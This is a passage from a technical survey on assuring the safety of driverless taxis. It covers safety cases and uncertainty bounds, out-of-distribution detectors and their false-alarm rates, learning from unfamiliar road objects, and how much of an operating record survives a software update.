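Koopman proposes to bootstrap on the safety case instead. The abstract gives little detail on how this would work, but Koopman and Wagner (2020) describe a similar approach in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*. They accept that a company will probably have to decide whether to deploy before it has enough crash data to be highly confident of safety. The company would base a reasonable initial expectation of safety on as much testing as practicable, rigorous engineering, a strong safety culture and a commitment to learn from operation. In return for accepting less confidence at the start, the public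 would get stricter monitoring through safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds tied to specific claims in the safety case.

For example, a safety case might claim that the taxi never loses track of a pedestrian within 50 metres for more than half a second. The company could measure this on every trip. If the taxis exceed that limit five times in the first week, the claim is in doubt and the company can stop the expansion, even though nobody has been hurt. If they stay within it, the record supports a specific step of the argument, which is more informative than 10,000 kilometres without a crash. But somebody must first think of the claim, and a taxi might hit a cable across the road before violating any indicator.

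Koopman also disagrees about what a company should try to show. Koopman (2024) defines acceptable safety as meeting every safety constraint, as shown by a safety case. The constraints include driving without negligence, distributing risk fairly and having no behaviour that would justify a recall, even if the net risk is acceptable. A fleet with an excellent crash rate could still fail this standard by regularly driving past stopped school buses. Koopman (2023) lists safety during public road testing as a separate requirement for a safe enough deployment, so a company could not excuse risks during testing by pointing to the safety of the finished product.

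### Doubt about the safety case

A safety case can also be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, make this point about careful assessments in general, without naming Koopman. Their examples include the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant. Suppose an assessor has probability p that a safety argument is correct. If it is, the chance of an accident on the next trip is at most q₁, and if it isn't, the chance could be as high as q₂. The assessor can then say only that the overall chance is at most

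p × q₁ + (1 − p) × q₂

With 99% confidence in a claim of 10⁻⁹ and a worst case of 10⁻³, the result is about 10⁻⁵, ten thousand times the claimed figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so proving 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻⁹ would barely change it. In the slides for the same work, Bishop and colleagues consider a new aircraft type with a claimed risk of one in a million per flight, 90% confidence in the argument, and no limit on how bad the aircraft could be if the argument is wrong. The upper bound on the risk for the first flight is then about 0.1.

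This is consistent with the earlier CBI example, in which an assessor could be 90% confident in a taxi before it had driven. Confidence here is the probability that the accident rate is below a limit, so a car far over the limit counts the same as one just over it. The chance of an accident on the next trip also depends on how far over the limit the car might be. Zhao and colleagues warn that the worst-case prior for one of these calculations is not the worst case for the other, and that using the wrong one makes the result too optimistic. If their assessor calculated the chance of a death in the first mile using the prior that puts bad cars just above the human rate, the result would be about a ninth of the human rate, whereas the true worst case for the same stated beliefs is a 10% chance.

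*Probing the Improbable* (2008) had divided risk in this way for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths would require the part of the risk due to a flawed safety argument to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The paper found no plausible numbers that met this limit without substantial further argument.

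Safe operation reduces the bound on the probability of an accident because it gradually rules out the worst possibilities. With 80% confidence in a claim of 10⁻⁵ per trip and no other limit, the bound on the first trip is about 20%. After 1,000 trips without an accident, it is about 10⁻⁴. Even a carefully reviewed safety case can't provide this evidence by itself, because the doubt concerns mistakes that the review may have missed. Koopman and Wagner also rely on feedback from operation, and Bishop and colleagues describe their 2022 method as part of the same movement towards safety cases that change with experience. The disagreement is mainly about what may justify the next stage. Koopman has the better argument about the first cars on the road, because a clean record is weak evidence at the beginning. The safety case has to justify those cars almost entirely, and operation can then show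 whether it was right.

The most useful improvement for the early period may be to add a second, weaker claim. Strigini (2025) considers a system with 90% confidence in a claim of 10⁻⁷ and a worst case of 10⁻² if the claim is wrong, which gives a bound of about 10⁻³. Safety analyses often contain facts that would support a "backup" claim, such as 10⁻⁴, even if the main argument failed, but engineers usually don't use them because the main claim makes them look unnecessary. If that backup claim were certain, the bound would fall to about 10⁻⁵. For a new taxi service, a backup claim about deaths might rest on keeping the cars below 20 miles per hour, since a collision at that speed is less likely to kill somebody, whatever the detector failed to recognise.

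## Finding unfamiliar situations and learning from them

A robotaxi might come upon an armchair lying in its lane. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar case. A network that had to give every point from a laser scanner one of its known labels labelled an armchair "road". The armchair was an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike those used to train the network.

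The taxi has to avoid the armchair immediately, and the company wants later releases to handle armchairs better. The encounter must pass through nine steps before it improves the software, and any of them can fail:

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection** | Sensor readings | An alarm | The network labels the armchair "road" with a high score |
| **Safe response** | The alarm | Slowing, stopping or a call for remote help | The taxi brakes hard for a shadow and the car behind hits it |
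| **Upload** | The last 30 seconds of sensor data | A stored clip | No alarm sounds, so the taxi overwrites the recording |
| **Triage** | Thousands of clips | A short list, ranked by danger | A reviewer dismisses the clip as litter |
| **Causal analysis** | The clip and the software's internal records | A stated cause | Engineers blame the network, but the dark fabric had reflected too little laser light |
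| **Labelling** | Clips of similar objects | Outlines and categories | One annotator writes "furniture" and another "debris" |
| **Retraining** | Old and new labelled data | A new network | The network gets worse at finding cyclists |
| **Targeted test** | The new network and armchairs it has not processed before | A miss rate | The testers reuse clips from the training data |
| **Release** | The tested software | An updated fleet | Another change in the same release introduces a new fault |

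### How detectors score unfamiliarity

An out-of-distribution detector usually computes a score for each input and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The simplest score is the distance d from the new input x to the nearest example x′ in the training set D, which Dietterich writes as

A(x) = min d(x, x′), taken over all x′ in D

Two photographs of the same car can differ in almost every pixel, so engineers usually compare features, the numbers z that a network computes just before its final layer. The Mahalanobis method, which Dietterich and Guyer (2022) describe in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, uses the average features μₖ of each category k and the covariance Σ of the features around those averages. The score is the smallest value, over all categories, of

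(z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

A deviation therefore counts more in directions where the training examples vary little. Other methods fit a probability density P(z) to the training features and use −log P(z) as the score.

A detector can also use the logits ℓₖ, the raw numbers that softmax converts into scores. Suppose a network has three categories. A clear picture of a pedestrian produces logits of 8, −4 and −4, and a picture of an odd object produces 4, −2 and −2. Softmax gives the top category more than 0.99 in both cases, but the maximum logit is half as large for the odd object, and a low maximum suggests an unfamiliar input. The energy score, −log Σ exp(ℓₖ), combines all the logits, and higher values indicate less familiar inputs. It is about −8 for the pedestrian and about −4 for the odd object.

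With an ensemble, developers train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. A common measure is

H(p̄) − average of H(pₘ)

where pₘ is the list of softmax scores from network m, p̄ is the average of those lists, and H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ is the entropy, which is high when the scores are spread over many categories. The measure is large when each network strongly favours one label but they favour different ones. If all the networks label the armchair "road", it is close to zero.

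Conformal prediction produces a set of labels that has at least a 1 − α chance of containing the correct one, where α is an error rate the engineer chooses. The engineer takes n labelled examples not used in training, calculates one minus the softmax score of the correct label for each, and sorts the results from smallest to largest. The threshold q is the value at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. For a new input, the set contains every label whose softmax score is at least 1 − q. With 999 examples and α at 5%, q is the 950th value, and the set has at least a 95% chance of containing the correct label.

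The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the 999 examples and the new one is equally likely. The new example's value is then equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. Daytime examples and a snowy night are not exchangeable. Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average, so the sets could fail much more than 5% of the time on wet nights if they fail less often elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues point to recent work on conformal bounds that depend on the system's state, which might reduce this problem.

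The guarantee fails completely for an armchair if the network has no category for it, because no set of known labels can contain the correct one. Dietterich (2021), in *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, therefore teaches prediction sets as a closed-world method and anomaly detection as an open-world one. Engineers can still use the same ranking argument to set an alarm threshold. If they set it at the 990th-lowest of 999 unfamiliarity scores from ordinary driving, at most 1% of further ordinary inputs will cause a false alarm, provided they are exchangeable with the first 999. This doesn't limit how many unfamiliar objects the detector will miss.

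### Missing what is familiar

Dietterich and Guyer compared these scores by training networks on some categories of photograph and testing them on others. They measured the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen image from a new category is scored as more unfamiliar than one from a training category. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across five tests, the AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.88 for the maximum logit and from 0.45 to 0.63 for the Mahalanobis method.

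They explain the difference with their familiarity hypothesis. A network learns features that respond to parts of known objects, such as wheels or ears. A new object activates fewer of these features, so its logits are lower. In one network, images from known categories strongly activated about ten features on average, and images from new categories about six. The detector therefore responds to the absence of familiar features, and the network doesn't need to represent what is new about the object.

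To test this, Dietterich and Guyer blurred the main object in each photograph and left the background sharp, so any feature whose activation changed had to depend on the object. When they then showed the network new kinds of object, features that normally respond to parts of known objects accounted for almost all the variation in the unfamiliarity score.

A detector that works this way predictably misses some kinds of novelty. Dietterich's example is an elephant with wings, which activates all the usual elephant features, so the detector treats it as an ordinary elephant. On the road, a van with a ladder sticking out two metres behind it might get the label "van" and a high logit, and the taxi could stop too late and hit the ladder. If the detector scores the whole image, it can also miss a new object beside a familiar one, so Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring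 each separately. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for new categories that closely resemble known ones and that networks tend to mistake for them with high confidence.

The opposite error is a false alarm for a familiar object that is partly hidden. Blurring the known objects reduced the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54 in Dietterich and Guyer's experiment. A pedestrian half hidden behind a parked car is a common sight but could score as more unfamiliar than the armchair.

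Ensembles may not solve the problem. Dietterich and Guyer expect only modest gains from measuring disagreement between networks if they all learned much the same features. Dietterich argues that finding real novelty requires distances or probability distributions over features, but these methods currently work worst on learned features and would need features that represent the wings.

### Results on real roads

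Until recently, researchers often tested laser-scanner detectors by treating a few rare categories in an ordinary driving dataset as unknown. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025) introduced a more realistic test using driving sequences with real objects on the road, including some the researchers had put there, such as buckets, chairs and surfboards.

Li and colleagues report results on its hidden test set for several detectors, all built on the same kind of network. Their own method multiplies an energy-like score by a learned weight to account for common categories, such as road, having far more points than rare ones, such as bicycles. They also trained it on artificial hazards, created by raising random patches of the road surface in recorded scans.

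| | Maximum logit | Ensemble | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AUROC** | 0.845 | 0.867 | 0.993 |
| **Ordinary points flagged when the detector finds 95% of hazard points** | 81.5% | 58.1% | 3.3% |
| **Average precision** | 0.95% | 5.2% | 61.3% |
| **Hazardous objects found** | 26% | 17% | 26% |
| **Reported objects that were real hazards** | about 1% | about 8% | about 40% |

Average precision is the share of flagged points that belong to hazards, averaged over thresholds. It is very low for the older detectors, even though their AUROC is fairly high, because so few points belong to hazards. The last row follows from the recall and recognition scores in the paper.

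The new method is a large improvement in one year, but it still found only about a quarter of the objects. An object counts as found only if the detector outlines it well enough, so some of the missed objects may still have produced an alarm that would have slowed a car. Even so, an assessor could not treat this detector as a dependable safeguard. The artificial hazards may also have prepared it better for lumps on the road than for, say, a cable hanging above the road. Developers of diagnostic software can run similar tests on *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for medical images.

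### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one camera frame in 10,000 contains something new, and a detector catches 95% of those frames but gives a false alarm on 1% of the rest. In a million frames, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 new ones and wrongly flags 9,999 ordinary ones, so only about 1 in 106 of its alarms is right. At ten frames a second, the taxi would have a false alarm about every ten seconds.

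In general, if r is the share of frames that are new, s is the share of those that the detector catches and f is its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

rs / [rs + (1 − r)f]

This problem is hard to see in many test sets because new objects are far more common in them than on a street. The simulated driving test in *Detecting What Matters* (2025) has about four new objects for every ten known ones. At that ratio, about 97% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct on the street, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

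The taxi could wait to respond until its detector raises an alarm in three frames in a row. If errors in different frames were independent, this would reduce false alarms to one in a million and still catch 86% of the new objects that stayed in view. But frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a shadow that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause another in the next. The taxi could also ignore harmless objects. *Detecting What Matters* sorts objects by whether they lie inside a danger zone around the car, so the taxi would not need to respond to an armchair on the pavement.

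The taxi's response also has to allow for the alarm usually being wrong. Braking hard every ten seconds would be dangerous, but slowing from 30 to 20 miles per hour does little harm and reduces the braking distance from about 18 metres to 8. The extra time lets the taxi collect more readings before it decides whether to stop or call for remote help.

Zheng and colleagues recommend the Simplex design for more serious alarms. A learned controller drives the car under ordinary conditions, and a monitor switches to a simpler, verified controller when it detects danger. The verified controller might stop the car at the kerb. But if it gets its list of obstacles from the network that labelled the armchair "road", it may steer the car into the armchair while still meeting its specification. The fallback needs a source of information that doesn't share the network's mistake.

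False alarms matter less for uploading clips, since a wasted upload hurts nobody, but they do take up reviewers' time. If a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each alarm, finding one new object takes about 53 minutes, most of it spent looking at clips of ordinary streets.

### Signals that do not depend on the network's doubt

Disagreement between sensors can reveal an object that a network has mislabelled with high confidence. For example, a camera network might label an area "road" while the laser scanner records points 80 centimetres above the road surface. A simple geometric check can detect this conflict without identifying the object. The check gives false alarms if rain scatters the laser light, and it misses objects that are nearly invisible to every sensor.

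Near-misses reveal dangerous behaviour whatever its cause. They are easy to find when the car came closer to something than its safety margin allows. Dietterich also describes counterfactual near-misses, such as when a pedestrian sees a car coming and jumps out of the way, so the car records that it kept the required two metres. To find these cases, engineers have to calculate how close the car would have come if the pedestrian had kept walking, then decide whether the pedestrian was escaping or just hurrying.

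Remote operators provide another signal when they take over or correct the car's plan. A cluster of interventions at one junction is worth investigating even if every detector score there was normal. The number of interventions also depends on staffing and company policy, so it can fall because operators have become busier. If the car requests help only when its software registers high uncertainty, those requests will miss the same cases as the detector.

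Complaints can reveal harms that don't show up in the car's data, such as a taxi blocking a fire engine without touching it. But complaints arrive late and seldom give the exact time of the incident. People also complain more about conspicuous behaviour than about dangerous behaviour that is hard to notice.

A monitor can also use the rain, the car's position on the map and the condition of its sensors to check whether the car has left its ODD. This is different from checking whether the input resembles what the network has learned from its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few examples in the training data. The network may even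 have failed to learn a sign that was in the training data, because developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. Conversely, a clear, empty motorway might closely resemble the training data of a taxi that is permitted to drive only in the city.

Some changes are too gradual to show up in a single frame. Hodge and colleagues discuss covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the correct labels for each input, p(y|x), do not. Its causes include heavier fog than the designers expected, a loosening camera mount, and a software module that uses Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. Engineers can detect it by comparing average scores over long periods. A shift of a twentieth of a standard deviation is undetectable in one frame, but across 10,000 independent frames it is five times the expected random error of the average.

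### What the triggers leave out

A fleet of cars records far more than it can upload, so the cars usually keep a clip only when some trigger fires. These clips are a biased sample of what the cars encounter. Suppose armchairs and hanging cables each appear 100 times a month, and the detector that triggers saving responds to 90% of the armchairs and 1% of the cables. The company then receives 90 clips of armchairs and one of a cable. It may conclude that cables hardly matter and retrain on armchairs, leaving the more dangerous problem with cables unfixed.

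Retraining also changes what triggers an upload. Once the network has been trained on armchairs, its uncertainty about them falls and the car stops uploading clips of them, whether or not it now drives around them correctly. A drop in uploads after a release is therefore poor evidence of improvement.

Uploading some clips at random, whatever their content, provides a comparison. If the company keeps each clip with a known probability π, it can estimate how common different situations are by counting each kept clip as 1/π clips. But random uploads will rarely include the objects of most interest. If the company uploads one clip in 1,000, it would expect to receive a clip of a cable only about once in ten months.

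The company can also use two different triggers to estimate how many hazards both missed. Suppose the network's uncertainty flags 60 hazards, sensor disagreement flags 50, and 30 appear on both lists. Sensor disagreement therefore caught half of the hazards on the first list. If it also caught half of all hazards, its 50 imply a total of about 100. The two triggers together found 80, so they missed about 20. Biologists estimate animal populations this way. The calculation assumes that the triggers miss hazards independently, but some hazards, such as a thin cable, may be hard for both to detect. If so, the triggers missed more than 20, and the missed hazards are disproportionately ones that neither trigger can find.

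### From a clip to a new release

After the armchair clip passes triage, engineers have to find out why the taxi handled the situation badly. Dietterich explains how the repair depends on the cause. If the object belongs to a new category, they collect examples and retrain the network. If the network found the object but the controller passed too close, they train the controller on more such manoeuvres. An unfamiliar kind of obstruction in front of a sensor may require another sensor, or more cautious driving whenever the network's uncertainty is high. A new hazard is harder to address because engineers have to work out when it occurs and may need to measure something the taxi has never measured.

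Labelling more armchairs could also help the car detect other unfamiliar objects. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on 10 categories of photograph, and another on the same 10 plus 80 more that were irrelevant to the task. The first network distinguished the 10 known categories from 10 new ones with an AUROC of 0.76, and the second with an AUROC of 0.89. A company might therefore benefit from labelling sofas, ladders and mattresses separately, even if the car treats them all as obstacles. This matters for heavy-tailed hazards, where fixing only the object in the clip achieves almost nothing.

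Adding the wrong training examples can make a detector worse. Most driving datasets contain objects without a category, such as rubbish bins and parking meters, which developers could use as examples of unknown objects. Li and colleagues found that a detector trained only on their artificial hazards had an average precision of 67% on validation data. Adding the uncategorised objects as definite examples of unknown objects reduced it to 11%, apparently because the detector learned to detect bins and meters. Treating them as only probable examples raised it to 74%. A network can also lose old abilities while it learns new ones (catastrophic forgetting), so developers usually mix earlier data into the retraining.

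The targeted test then requires armchairs that the network has not processed before, in different positions, materials and light. If the network detects 59 such armchairs without a miss, testers can reject a miss rate above 5% at 95% confidence, as long as the 59 are a fair sample of the armchairs on real roads. Hodge and colleagues call for independent testers and for verification data that the training team can't use. A good result supports only a claim about armchairs and doesn't show whether the retrained version is safer overall.

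ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, makes this loop part of a formal lifecycle. Engineers derive the learned component's safety requirements from the vehicle's, choose a design and data to meet them, test the result, analyse the remaining errors and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. If a step reveals a shortfall, they return to an earlier one. Datasets have a similar lifecycle, with requirements, design, checks and maintenance. Information from vehicles in use feeds back into both lifecycles.

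In the armchair case, engineers following this lifecycle would add a clip to the training set and also correct the dataset requirement that should have covered large objects lying in the road. Hodge and colleagues add that developers should write an update strategy before deployment, setting out how they will respond to an alarm, judge its impact and fix the problem. Without this strategy, a company might have to decide under commercial pressure whether encountering one armchair justifies stopping the fleet.

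### Adapting without full retraining

Even a fast company needs days or weeks to complete this loop, and until then every taxi in the fleet has the same weakness. Some researchers want systems to adapt by themselves, within a few encounters with a new situation. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem as sudden, unannounced changes that degrade performance and leave too little time or data to retrain from scratch. It contrasts systems that adapt by themselves with driverless fleets, which rely on developers to retrain the software.

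Much of the evidence comes from SAIL-ON, a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2019 to 2023. Ten teams built adaptive agents, and six other teams tested them in games such as Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds, and on perception tasks. The testers kept their changes to the games and tasks secret, because a designer who knows about a change can prepare for it. A comparable change in chess might be returning captured pieces to the board after a delay.

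Each trial began with the ordinary game, and the testers changed it at an undisclosed point. They compared the adaptive agent with a strong conventional one that could not adapt. Suppose the conventional agent won 80% of games before the change and 40% after it, while the adaptive agent won 60% after it. The adaptive agent's "novelty reaction performance" would be its 60% divided by the conventional agent's original 80%, or 0.75. Its share of the two agents' combined performance after the change would be 60/(60 + 40), or 0.6. The testers also calculated these figures for the first 10% of games after the change, to measure how quickly each agent recovered.

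Several agents adapted by repairing an explicit model of the game. When an action did not have the result an agent predicted, the agent searched for a small change to the model's rules that would explain the difference, then planned with the revised rules. This needs far fewer examples than retraining a network.

The programme also found that good performance after a change did not depend directly on detecting it accurately. Some agents were robust because their methods never relied on the detail that had changed. Identifying the type of change also did little to help agents adapt to it. In driving, this favours general precautions, such as steering around any solid object, over responses that depend on first recognising the object as an armchair.

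These results don't transfer easily to a taxi. An agent in a game can try an action to see what happens, and the worst outcome is a lost game. In the perception tasks, agents couldn't learn a new category until somebody supplied correct labels. Holder and colleagues report that people still outperformed the agents when both faced unfamiliar physics in a version of Angry Birds. A car that rewrote its own driving rules on the road would also differ from the version the assessor had approved.

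A safer form of adaptation would only let the car become more careful. If it braked less effectively on an icy street than its model predicted, it could immediately slow down and leave longer gaps, following a rule that an assessor had already examined. This would not help with an armchair that the network had labelled "road", because the car's predictions would appear correct until the collision.

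## What a software update does to earlier evidence

A taxi company has to change its driving software to teach it about armchairs, and the miles the fleet has already driven are evidence about the old software.

Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and the company updates the software every six weeks, so each version drives 12 million miles. If a version has no serious crash, the failure-free formula supports a rate of at most 3.0/12 million, or about one per 4 million miles, at 95% confidence. When the next version replaces it, strictly speaking, the count returns to zero. A full year without a serious crash would cover 104 million miles and support a limit of about one per 35 million, but only if all those miles counted for the current version. That would require the company to run one version all year and leave its known faults in place.

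IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic systems, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, as Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. They think one could reasonably call this too harsh. A small change can make a system much less reliable, but it rarely does, so the old record is still relevant. It is hard to work out how much less weight that record should carry after a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* reports that, in current practice, assessors often either reuse the whole record or discard it.

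### How retraining breaks what worked

In hand-written software, an engineer can often confine a change to one module and check what depends on it. But retraining a neural network adjusts weights throughout the network, so training on examples of armchairs can change how it labels a cyclist.

Researchers call a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026), a paper on language models, defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong. Suppose a company tests two versions of a pedestrian detector on the same 100,000 pedestrians:

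| | New version finds | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version finds** | 98,600 | 400 |
| **Old version misses** | 700 | 300 |

The new version finds 99.3% of the pedestrians, up from 99.0%, but it misses 400 of the 99,000 that the old version found, a negative flip rate of about 0.4%. These new misses would matter less if they were scattered at random. But if 300 of them were wheelchair users, and the test set contained only 1,000 wheelchair users, the new version would miss at least 30% of that group.

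*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), which studies image classifiers, reports that negative flips are most likely when the number of categories grows. This is because a new category can shrink the margin, which is the gap between the raw score of the correct category and the highest score among the others. Suppose an image of a person in a wheelchair scores 6 for "pedestrian" and 2 for every other category. A small shift in the scores won't change the label. But if developers add the category "shopping trolley" and the image scores 5.5 for it, a shift of just over half a point can change the label. So labelling sofas, ladders and mattresses separately can help a detector recognise unfamiliar objects, but it also creates new ways to mislabel familiar ones.

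Engineers also can't rely on the network's own outputs to reveal which cases will flip. *No Universal Signal* tested whether signals available when a model runs could predict flips, and found none that did so universally. *Mitigating Negative Flips* adds that even cases the old version labelled with high confidence can flip.

Waymo's trouble with school buses may be a regression of this kind. In the autumn of 2025, its taxis slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses were still stopped. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025), the company recalled 3,067 vehicles and had updated all of them by 17 November. The recall covers software from the 20 August release until the 5 November release, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator. That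 start date suggests that the August release introduced the fault, but doesn't prove it. American schools also return around August, so an older fault could have gone unnoticed over the summer.

Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. By the district's account, five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. Some of those five cars may not yet have had the repaired software, since Waymo finished updating the fleet only on 17 November. But the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, has been examining an incident on 12 January 2026, well after the update. According to the recall document, none of the cars hit anybody while passing a bus, so a company that counted only crashes would have found nothing wrong with the August release.

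### Tests before a release

Developers commonly look for regressions by replaying logged cases through the new version, which works best if the logs are detailed. Salako and Muhammad describe records that carry the software version, the operating conditions and the sensor inputs for each decision, so that engineers can select, say, every decision made in a city, by day, on dry roads, at 10 to 15 metres per second. Replay works well for a detector, because the recorded image is the same whichever version processes it. It works less well for the software that chooses the car's path. If the new version would have braked a second earlier, a cyclist behind would have reacted differently, but the recording shows only the reaction to the old version, so engineers have to simulate the cyclist.

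To find a problem like the one with wheelchair users, the company can also keep a separate test set for each important condition and require the new version to do no worse on any of them. Suppose it has 200 such sets, and each check wrongly reports a regression 5% of the time. A release that made nothing worse would still fail about ten checks, and engineers who see this with every release may learn to ignore the failures. Stricter thresholds reduce the false alarms but let small regressions pass. Regressions are hardest to detect in rare conditions. If a set contains only 50 wheelchair users and the true miss rate rises from 2% to 6%, the expected number of misses rises from one to three, a difference that could easily be chance.

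In silent running, also called shadow mode, the new version processes live sensor data while the old version drives. Engineers then examine where the two versions' decisions differ. The hypothetical fleet could collect 2 million miles of comparisons in a week, in current traffic and without the new version's mistakes putting anyone at risk. But the old version controls the car, so if the new one would approach junctions 5 miles per hour faster, silent running can't test how it handles arriving at that speed.

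Developers can also try to prevent regressions during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises several methods. One is distillation, in which the new network learns partly to reproduce the old one's outputs. Another is constrained optimisation, in which the negative flip rate is capped at a fixed constant, which can be zero. But a limit that holds on the training data may not hold on the street. Other methods keep the old version running and choose between the two outputs case by case. A taxi could treat a shape as a pedestrian whenever either version does. It would never miss a pedestrian that the old version would have found in the same images, but it would brake for both versions' false alarms.

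### Carrying the old record over

Passing these tests gives an assessor reason to believe that the new version is no worse than the old one. Safety arguments have long used such beliefs. European railways use the phrase "globally at least equivalent", and American regulators may judge a medical device "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one. A research group centred on City, University of London, has worked out how much of the old operating record an assessor who holds such a belief can still use. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, counted only the new system's operation, and Zhao and colleagues then included the old system's operation as well.

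They extend conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which reports the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs. As before, the assessor believes with probability a that the old version's death rate is at most ε, the engineers' target, and wants confidence that the new version's rate is no higher than b, the human rate. No version can have a rate below the floor l. The assessor now adds a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. The worst prior that fits these beliefs has three parts:

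| Probability | Old version's death rate | New version's death rate |
|---|---|---|
| **a + φ − 1** | ε | ε |
| **1 − a** | just over b | just over b |
| **1 − φ** | l | just over b |

In the last row, the update has replaced an almost perfect version with one that is barely unacceptable. After m miles without a death on the old version and n on the new one, each row's probability is multiplied by the chance of that record:

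G = (a + φ − 1)(1 − ε)^(m+n)

H = (1 − a)(1 − b)^(m+n)

J = (1 − φ)(1 − l)^m (1 − b)^n

confidence = G / (G + H + J)

This holds when φ is greater than 1 − a. With a weaker belief, the guaranteed confidence is zero.

In the earlier example, with a = 0.9 and a target of one hundredth of the human death rate, the old version needed 69 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, J disappears, old and new miles count equally, and the new version needs no miles of its own. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles. The hypothetical fleet would take more than nine weeks to drive that far, but each version lasts only six weeks.

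A 1% doubt matters this much because the old version's record can't reduce it. Sixty-nine million miles without a death cut the second row's weight from 0.1 to about 0.047, since a bad old version would probably have killed somebody by then. The third row's weight stays at 0.01 because an almost perfect old version would have produced exactly this record. Only miles driven on the new version can reduce that weight.

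With φ = 0.95, the formula gives about 73 million further miles. Without the old record, the new version would need only 69 million, if the assessor could be 90% sure that it met the target in its own right. With φ = 0.8, the requirement is about 177 million (Zhao and colleagues give around 170 million), and no old record, however long, would bring it below about 160 million. An assessor who is "fairly sure" that an update was an improvement therefore gains little or nothing from this argument.

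A very long record for the old version can even count against the new one. With φ = 0.99, the new version needs no driving of its own once the old one has completed about 93 million miles without a death. But after about 14 billion such miles, the new version needs driving again. Such a long record makes it likely that the old version was close to perfect, and in the worst prior, an almost perfect old version is always followed by a bad new one. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that nobody believes this. They reply that nothing the assessor has stated rules it out, and that an absurd worst case should prompt the assessor to check whether the evidence supports some further belief.

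Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, supply one. They suppose that the new version is no worse with probability φ whatever the old version's true failure rate. They call this unconditional improvement, and it removes the strange result. As the old record grows, confidence in the new version rises towards a limit of

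φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Before the new version has driven, n is zero and the limit is φ. So an assessor who is 95% sure of unconditional improvement, and has a very long clean record for the old version, can be almost 95% confident in the new one before it drives. More driving by the old version can't raise that confidence above 95%. The 2022 paper proves the result only for this limit and leaves the calculation for shorter records to later work.

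### What justifies "no worse than before"

Once the old record is long, its length therefore matters less than the value of φ. Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence for φ, some much stronger than others.

We can be most confident that an update hasn't made a system less safe when it only adds an independent safety monitor. If the monitor can only make the system safer, the new system fails only in situations where the old one would also have failed, so its failure probability can't be higher, however likely each situation is. For the taxi, the monitor might be a separate emergency brake that responds to any solid object. Some doubt remains because the brake might fire for no reason.

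Repairing known defects gives weaker support, because repairs sometimes introduce new faults. The assessor would base φ on how often similar repairs have made similar systems worse. The argument that the developer built the new version by a better process is weaker still. Better processes produce better systems on average, but the new version might be unusually bad for its process, or the old one unusually good. Evidence of a better process does not support unconditional improvement, because the better the old version turns out to be, the harder it is to match.

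The subset argument does not apply to a retrained network, because every negative flip is a situation in which the new version fails and the old one did not. The developer has to rely on the short history of earlier releases. To show at 95% confidence that no more than 5% of releases are worse than their predecessors, it would need 59 releases in a row that were no worse, which would take nearly seven years at one release every six weeks. For 1%, it would need 299 releases and more than 34 years. It would also have to know which releases were worse, and it couldn't tell this for deaths. Support for a φ of 0.99 for a retrained network would therefore have to come mostly from the design and from tests before release.

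Some updates aren't meant to improve safety. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a company may change a vehicle to improve its performance, such as by making it less hesitant at junctions, and the claim that safety is "no worse" then needs a separate argument. They also list combining evidence across many successive changes as an unsolved problem. Taxi fleets normally go through many such changes. If a car is updated every six weeks and each update has a 1% chance of making it worse, the chance of at least one bad update in a year is about 8%.

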